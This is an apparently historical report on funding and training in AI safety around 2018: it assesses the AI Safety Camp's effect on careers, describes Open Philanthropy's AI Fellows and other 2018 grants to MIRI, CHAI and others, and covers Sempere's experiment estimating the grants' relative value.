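The camp was later assessed more systematically than any of MIRI's programmes. In 2024 Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a small research consultancy, tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. They looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or its safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. They then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight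 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

They also surveyed participants from every camp. Four of the 24 who answered said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But only about a tenth of all participants replied, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. If the camp was pivotal for no one else, the share would be 1.6% of all participants. Holton and Yagudin gave more weight to the career histories and estimated the share at 5–10%.

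They then estimated the cost of each new researcher, assuming 100 participants a year and using the lowest and highest annual budgets that the organisers had proposed:

| Annual budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The published estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle results. Holton and Yagudin compared it with grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, made to people learning the skills for AI safety work. The grants averaged $53,000 a year, so the camp looked cheap even if every grant had produced a researcher.

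A representative of MATS, a more selective programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, objected to comparisons of this kind. MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, and some of them have already been through the camp. The representative thought a lack of training and mentorship limited the supply of researchers more than a lack of money did, so a funder could not simply choose the cheaper programme. One of the camp's organisers agreed that the programmes served different purposes but rejected the idea of a pipeline, because real careers were much less orderly.

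The assessment also had a possible conflict of interest. The organisers commissioned it for $10,000 and could comment on it before publication. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and Leech had been in the gridworld team in Gran Canaria. Sam Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find that the camp had changed almost nobody's career. Readers could check the main steps of the method, but deciding whether somebody would have become a researcher without the camp is largely a matter of judgement.

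The figures are even weaker evidence about 2018. Holton and Yagudin did not trace the careers of the first camp's participants, and the three camps they studied took place online. If the 5–10% rate had held in Gran Canaria, the camp would have produced one or two new researchers from its 21 participants. The true share could have been lower, because few people outside the field had heard of AI safety in 2018 and those who applied were probably more committed to it already. One commenter made this point to explain how the first camp could accept about 80% of its applicants, whereas MATS was accepting about 15% by the time of the assessment. But the same commenter thought the encouragement people got from the camp worked far better in person.

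### Doubts about the research, and the camp in 2026

When AI Safety Camp ran short of money in late 2023, critics pointed out that it had produced few papers since 2021 and none recently at a top conference. They argued that the number of recruits was the wrong thing to measure, because a handful of people may make most of a field's progress. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund had recommended against supporting the 2023 camp because only a small fraction of the proposed projects seemed promising, but still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps.

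The organisers replied that the camp was for learning by doing and that they did not push participants to publish in prestigious places. They thought most of its value lay in the skills people gained, and said many alumni had other publications that the critics had not counted. One alumnus, Lucius Bushnaq, said the camp had been pivotal for him. He became a researcher at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that two alumni helped to found. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, based on an independent alignment researcher's interviews with participants and mentors, supports the organisers' account. Participants mainly used the camp to test whether research suited them and to show others what they could do, and the research mattered less. Some found that they did not want to do alignment research, which the researcher also counted as a success. Most mentors had made little difference, since few had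 put in much time.

This is a reasonable defence of the camp as a place to try research, but a weaker argument for funding the projects themselves, whose later success has been very uneven. Teams from the first nine camps later raised about $1.4 million in grants, and two projects from the seventh and eighth camps account for nearly two-thirds of that.

The camp had run 11 times by spring 2026. It is now a three-month online programme in which project leaders propose the research and participants apply to join them. The tenth edition, in 2025, drew 405 applications for 32 projects, according to the AI Safety Camp. The camp's announcement for the eleventh, which ran from January to April 2026, listed projects ranging from finding the mechanisms behind a language model's reasoning to making short videos about the loss of control over AI. In an appeal, the organisers said they had also doubled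 the number of projects campaigning to pause or stop AI development, from five to ten. Ellen was still running the campaigning projects, while Linsefors had gone back to research.

Money was still tight for the AI Safety Camp in early 2026, when its organisers were trying to raise up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition, including their own salaries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations until the end of March. In their appeal, the organisers also promised to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them.

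## Open Philanthropy's AI Fellows and its 2018 grants

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy funded its first class of AI Fellows, offering PhD students up to five years of support, while the AI Safety Camp and MIRI's programmes supported newcomers for a few months at most. The fellowship was one of nine grants Open Philanthropy made that year under the heading of AI risk. These grants exclude much of the money that reached the field in 2018, because Open Philanthropy had already promised several organisations multi-year support.

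### The seven fellows

More than 180 people applied, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), so fewer than one in 25 succeeded. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Applicants did not need to be working on safety already. The fellows had a "broad mandate" to choose the research they thought most valuable and to do whatever they thought most likely to make AI turn out well. Open Philanthropy also wanted them to become a community, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year to discuss their work and meet other researchers.

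Three of the seven already worked on problems close to safety. Aditi Raghunathan, at Stanford, wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable even when someone tries to fool them. Felix Berkenkamp, at ETH Zurich, developed methods with theoretical safety guarantees for robots learning in uncertain surroundings. Ruth Fong, at Oxford, tried to explain how neural networks represent information internally.

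The other four did more general AI research. Noam Brown, at Carnegie Mellon, had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison, an Oxford student who also worked at DeepMind, had helped start its AlphaGo project and now studied methods of inference and optimisation. Jon Gauthier, at MIT, built computer models of how people learn and understand language. Michael Janner, who was about to start at Berkeley, hoped to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines.

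Six of the seven had already begun their PhDs, mostly under well-known supervisors, so the fellowship probably did not decide whether they became researchers. The difference it made depended mainly on whether it changed what they worked on. Raghunathan later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave the university $343,235 in 2022 for her research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. This work is relevant to safety, but she was already interested in the subject when she won the fellowship.

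Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, put the cost of the 2018 class at $1,135,000 over five years in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). The figure was uncertain because tuition fees and exchange rates could change. Open Philanthropy later raised the estimate to $1,245,000, or about $178,000 a fellow. By 2021 the fellowship offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, according to Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). Students who already had funding could also apply if the community appealed to them.

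### Later classes and the question of relevance

Open Philanthropy chose a new class every year until 2022:

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | Not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The five classes had 40 fellows and cost about $8.7 million. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, but the 2021 class was the smallest. Good Ventures initially listed five fellows for that year, at a cost of $1.3 million.

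The main criticism was that Open Philanthropy was paying excellent students to do research that had little to do with safety. A private donor who read the first fellows' papers at the end of 2018 thought most were not very relevant, but that it was too early to judge a programme announced that May. Ryan Carey, who had coached software engineers for 80,000 Hours, made the point more forcefully in 2020, in a comment on Gertler's *Open Philanthropy: Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (2020), a repost of the organisation's annual review. Carey thought the selection gave a lot of weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications, and very little to the relevance of their work. In his own research on AI risk, he had come across only a few papers by fellows. He also expected good researchers in unrelated areas to take the money without changing direction much.

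A commenter called catherio, probably Catherine Olsson, replied on behalf of the programme. Olsson had written 80,000 Hours' engineering guide and was by then helping to run the fellowship. She asked critics to see the fellowship as a community that would take years to build, rather than as separate scholarships. Carey answered that the value of a community could also depend on whether its members were interested in relevant problems. The two planned to discuss it in a call, but had not done so four months later.

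The later classes suggest that Carey had a point. None of the profiles of the 2018 fellows mentioned alignment, but six of the eleven fellows in 2022 were trying to make AI systems follow human values or wishes, according to Open Philanthropy's profiles. The field had grown by then, so there were more such students to choose from, and the change may have had little to do with a new selection policy. Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the 2022 fellowships equally with the Future of Life Institute, which had begun offering its own.

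The 2022 class of AI Fellows is the last in Open Philanthropy's grants database. The Future of Life Institute did not accept applications for its own fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme's direction.

### The other grants of 2018

The fellowship made up a little over a quarter of the new money in Open Philanthropy's 2018 list of AI grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
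|---|---|---|
| AI Fellows | $1,245,000 | PhD support for seven students |
| UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | Research on robustness and interpretability |
| Ought | $525,000 | General support |
| University of Oxford | $429,770 | Research on the global politics of AI |
| Wilson Center | $400,000 | AI policy seminars in Washington |
| Two students | $159,000 | Scholarships |
| MIRI | $150,000 | Retraining programme |
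| AI Impacts | $100,000 | Research on strategic questions about AI |
| Stanford University | $100,000 | Research on machine learning security |

These grants total about $4.25 million, or $4.14 million using the fellowship's original amount. More than a third went directly to people in training, through the fellowship, the scholarships and the retraining programme. The Berkeley funding also paid for PhD students and summer undergraduates to work with Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar.

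Open Philanthropy awarded the two scholarships, to Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, on slightly different grounds from the fellowships. It wanted to support early-career researchers who were both qualified and "value-aligned", meaning that they shared its aims. It made its Stanford grant largely because of one PhD student, Florian Tramèr, whom it considered very strong. Tramèr and his supervisor, Dan Boneh, studied how trained models behave in the worst case. Open Philanthropy also funded Ought, a new organisation that wanted to use machine learning to help people think. Together with a grant from Paul Christiano, this funding would let Ought hire up to three people and operate for one to three years, according to Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018).

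The 2018 total of $4 million is not comparable to the roughly $40 million of 2017, because most of the 2017 money came from multi-year grants that were still running. If three of the older grants, to OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI, are spread evenly over their terms, they supplied over $12 million in 2018, most of it to OpenAI.

The list also leaves out two large awards. Karnofsky said the largest AI recommendation of 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy formally awarded the grant in 2019, so it appears under 2018 in the annual review and under 2019 in the grants database.

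The other award went to FHI, which also worked on biosecurity. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy began a series of awards worth up to £13.4 million over three years, and eventually committed about $12.25 million. It filed these under global catastrophic risks rather than AI. Two of the largest parts mattered for the supply of researchers because they paid for a new education and training programme and for staff in AI governance. How much of the money belongs in a 2018 total for AI safety cannot be determined, because Open Philanthropy revised the amount five times up to January 2021 and did not break it down by subject.

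### MIRI and CHAI

MIRI received $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but only the $150,000 for retraining came from a new grant. The other $1.25 million was one year's share of a $3.75 million grant from October 2017.

Open Philanthropy had been much more cautious in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000. It doubted that MIRI's mathematical approach was as valuable as other safety research, and it found the technical quality hard to assess. It also worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had made few others in the field. It changed its mind mainly because of a review by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. The reviewer praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical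 on balance, but it now thought there was a real chance that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike everyone else's.

Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million was 45% of what MIRI had planned to spend in 2018 but only a third of what it actually spent. Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its support for other organisations in a similar way. In 2017, for example, it said it expected its next grant to 80,000 Hours to be no larger than what that group raised from other donors that year.

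The donor who had read the fellows' papers objected that such limits at best forced charities to spend more on fundraising and outside donors to spend more time on research, and at worst left good projects without money. The limit did MIRI little obvious harm in 2018, because it raised just over $5.1 million from 637 contributors, including $1.02 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Having several sources of money also made MIRI less vulnerable if Open Philanthropy changed its mind. A new organisation without MIRI's following would have found it much harder to raise the other half.

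Open Philanthropy changed how it set some grant amounts. In 2019 a committee set the size of MIRI's next grant at $2,652,500 over two years. The grant would help pay for MIRI's research, summer fellows, workshops and internships.

The same donor had a more serious complaint about MIRI's decision to keep most of its new research private. Some results might be dangerous to publish, and a donor who insisted on seeing them would be rewarding carelessness. But an organisation that had produced nothing useful could also use secrecy as an excuse. Large donors could inspect the work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but the donor saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. After giving to MIRI for many years, the donor gave to CHAI instead in 2018, because the quality and amount of CHAI's research were impressive. MIRI's large budget and reserves also counted against it.

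MIRI's own scores show how little information outsiders had. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older mathematical research, had predicted how much progress that research would make in five areas in 2018. The published work fell short of the prediction in three areas and matched it in two. MIRI said that more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and that the scores did not reflect its overall progress. Outsiders could not check this explanation, though it may well have been true.

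Open Philanthropy made no new AI grant to CHAI itself in 2018, because the centre still had money from the five-year grant of $5,555,550 that had launched it in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) argued that new academic centres were a common part of successful attempts to build a field, and that this one would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps specialise in it. Open Philanthropy also thought Stuart Russell was more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of similar standing. The 2018 Berkeley grants paid for Abbeel's and Tamar's own project and did not renew CHAI's funding, although Abbeel belonged to CHAI's faculty.

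### Other funders

The Future of Life Institute was the other main source of research grants. In 2018 it split $2 million among ten people, mostly university professors. This was its second round of grants, and it focused more on very advanced AI than the first.

Donors had complained that the Long-Term Future Fund made too few grants, and by late 2018 it had new managers and had promised regular grant rounds. Its *November 2018* (2018) announced five grants totaling $95,500. They included $21,000 for the second year of an AI safety summer school and about $4,500 for a meeting of safety researchers alongside the year's main machine learning conference. MIRI received $40,000 despite its new secrecy. Ought received only $10,000 because it seemed to be short of suitable staff rather than money.

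Small projects, by contrast, were short of money. More than 50 applied after a very short call for proposals. The managers would have liked to give them about $250,000, but the fund had only about $120,000, and there was no time to evaluate every promising application. They estimated that they could find about $800,000 worth of good small projects a year. Open Philanthropy had far more money but made only nine AI grants, none of them below $100,000 apart from the individual scholarships. A newcomer could therefore struggle to get a few thousand dollars to organise an event or try out an idea, even though those in the field generally believed it was short of people.

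More money and respectability also brought in weaker work. The donor who had stopped supporting MIRI complained that many papers only suggested that machines should learn ethics from data, and that peer review did little to filter them out. Experienced researchers ignored such papers, but newcomers could waste months on them and outsiders might judge the field by them. The donor did not name examples, partly from reluctance to be the only one to break the custom of ignoring them, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was.

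### What were the grants worth?

Four years later, Nuño Sempere, a researcher who studies ways of evaluating charitable projects, asked six friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety to judge the relative value of the nine grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* describes the exercise. The six included Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, the directors of the consultancy that later assessed the AI Safety Camp. Sempere asked them to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant rather than the value of the project it funded, because a grant might add little if the project could have found money elsewhere.

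The participants first made two sets of estimates:

1. They compared the grants in pairs, giving a range for how many times more valuable one was than the other. An app turned the answers into a single scale.
2. They sorted the grants into groups and compared each with a reference grant from its group. They then compared the reference grants with one year of Paul Christiano's work.

They looked at both results, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and then gave a final estimate. The exercise took each person two or three hours.

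Many participants thought most of the value came from a single grant. One attributed 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant for research on the global politics of AI, more than three times the share given to the two scholarships, which ranked next. The group considered several other grants close to worthless and disagreed about whether some had done harm.

The first two sets of estimates were surprisingly inconsistent. Each estimate was a range that the participant was 90% sure contained the true value. Five people used both methods on nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases their two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. One person's ranges did not overlap for six of the nine grants. Participants had evidently been far too confident in at least one of their answers.

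The estimates agreed much more closely after the discussion. For the Oxford grant, all six final ranges overlapped, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where the grants together were worth about 100, so it would have overlapped with almost anything. Sempere considered the agreement weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have shared what they knew or just followed the group. His briefing to them had also included some of his own opinions. He thought the method could be useful for quick evaluations and finding disagreements, but recommended a slower one for important decisions.

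Sempere's alternative was to write out the steps by which a grant might matter and estimate each one. He tried this on the Oxford governance group, led by Allan Dafoe. He supposed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. If so, Dafoe's group might raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Sempere concluded that the group reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points, though his figures multiply to 0.16. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, his estimate was 0.52 points.

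The argument depends mostly on the improvement from 50% to 55%. Sempere chose that figure mainly because Dafoe had since become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. Sempere thought a better estimate of the improvement might be anywhere from less than half a percentage point to more than five.
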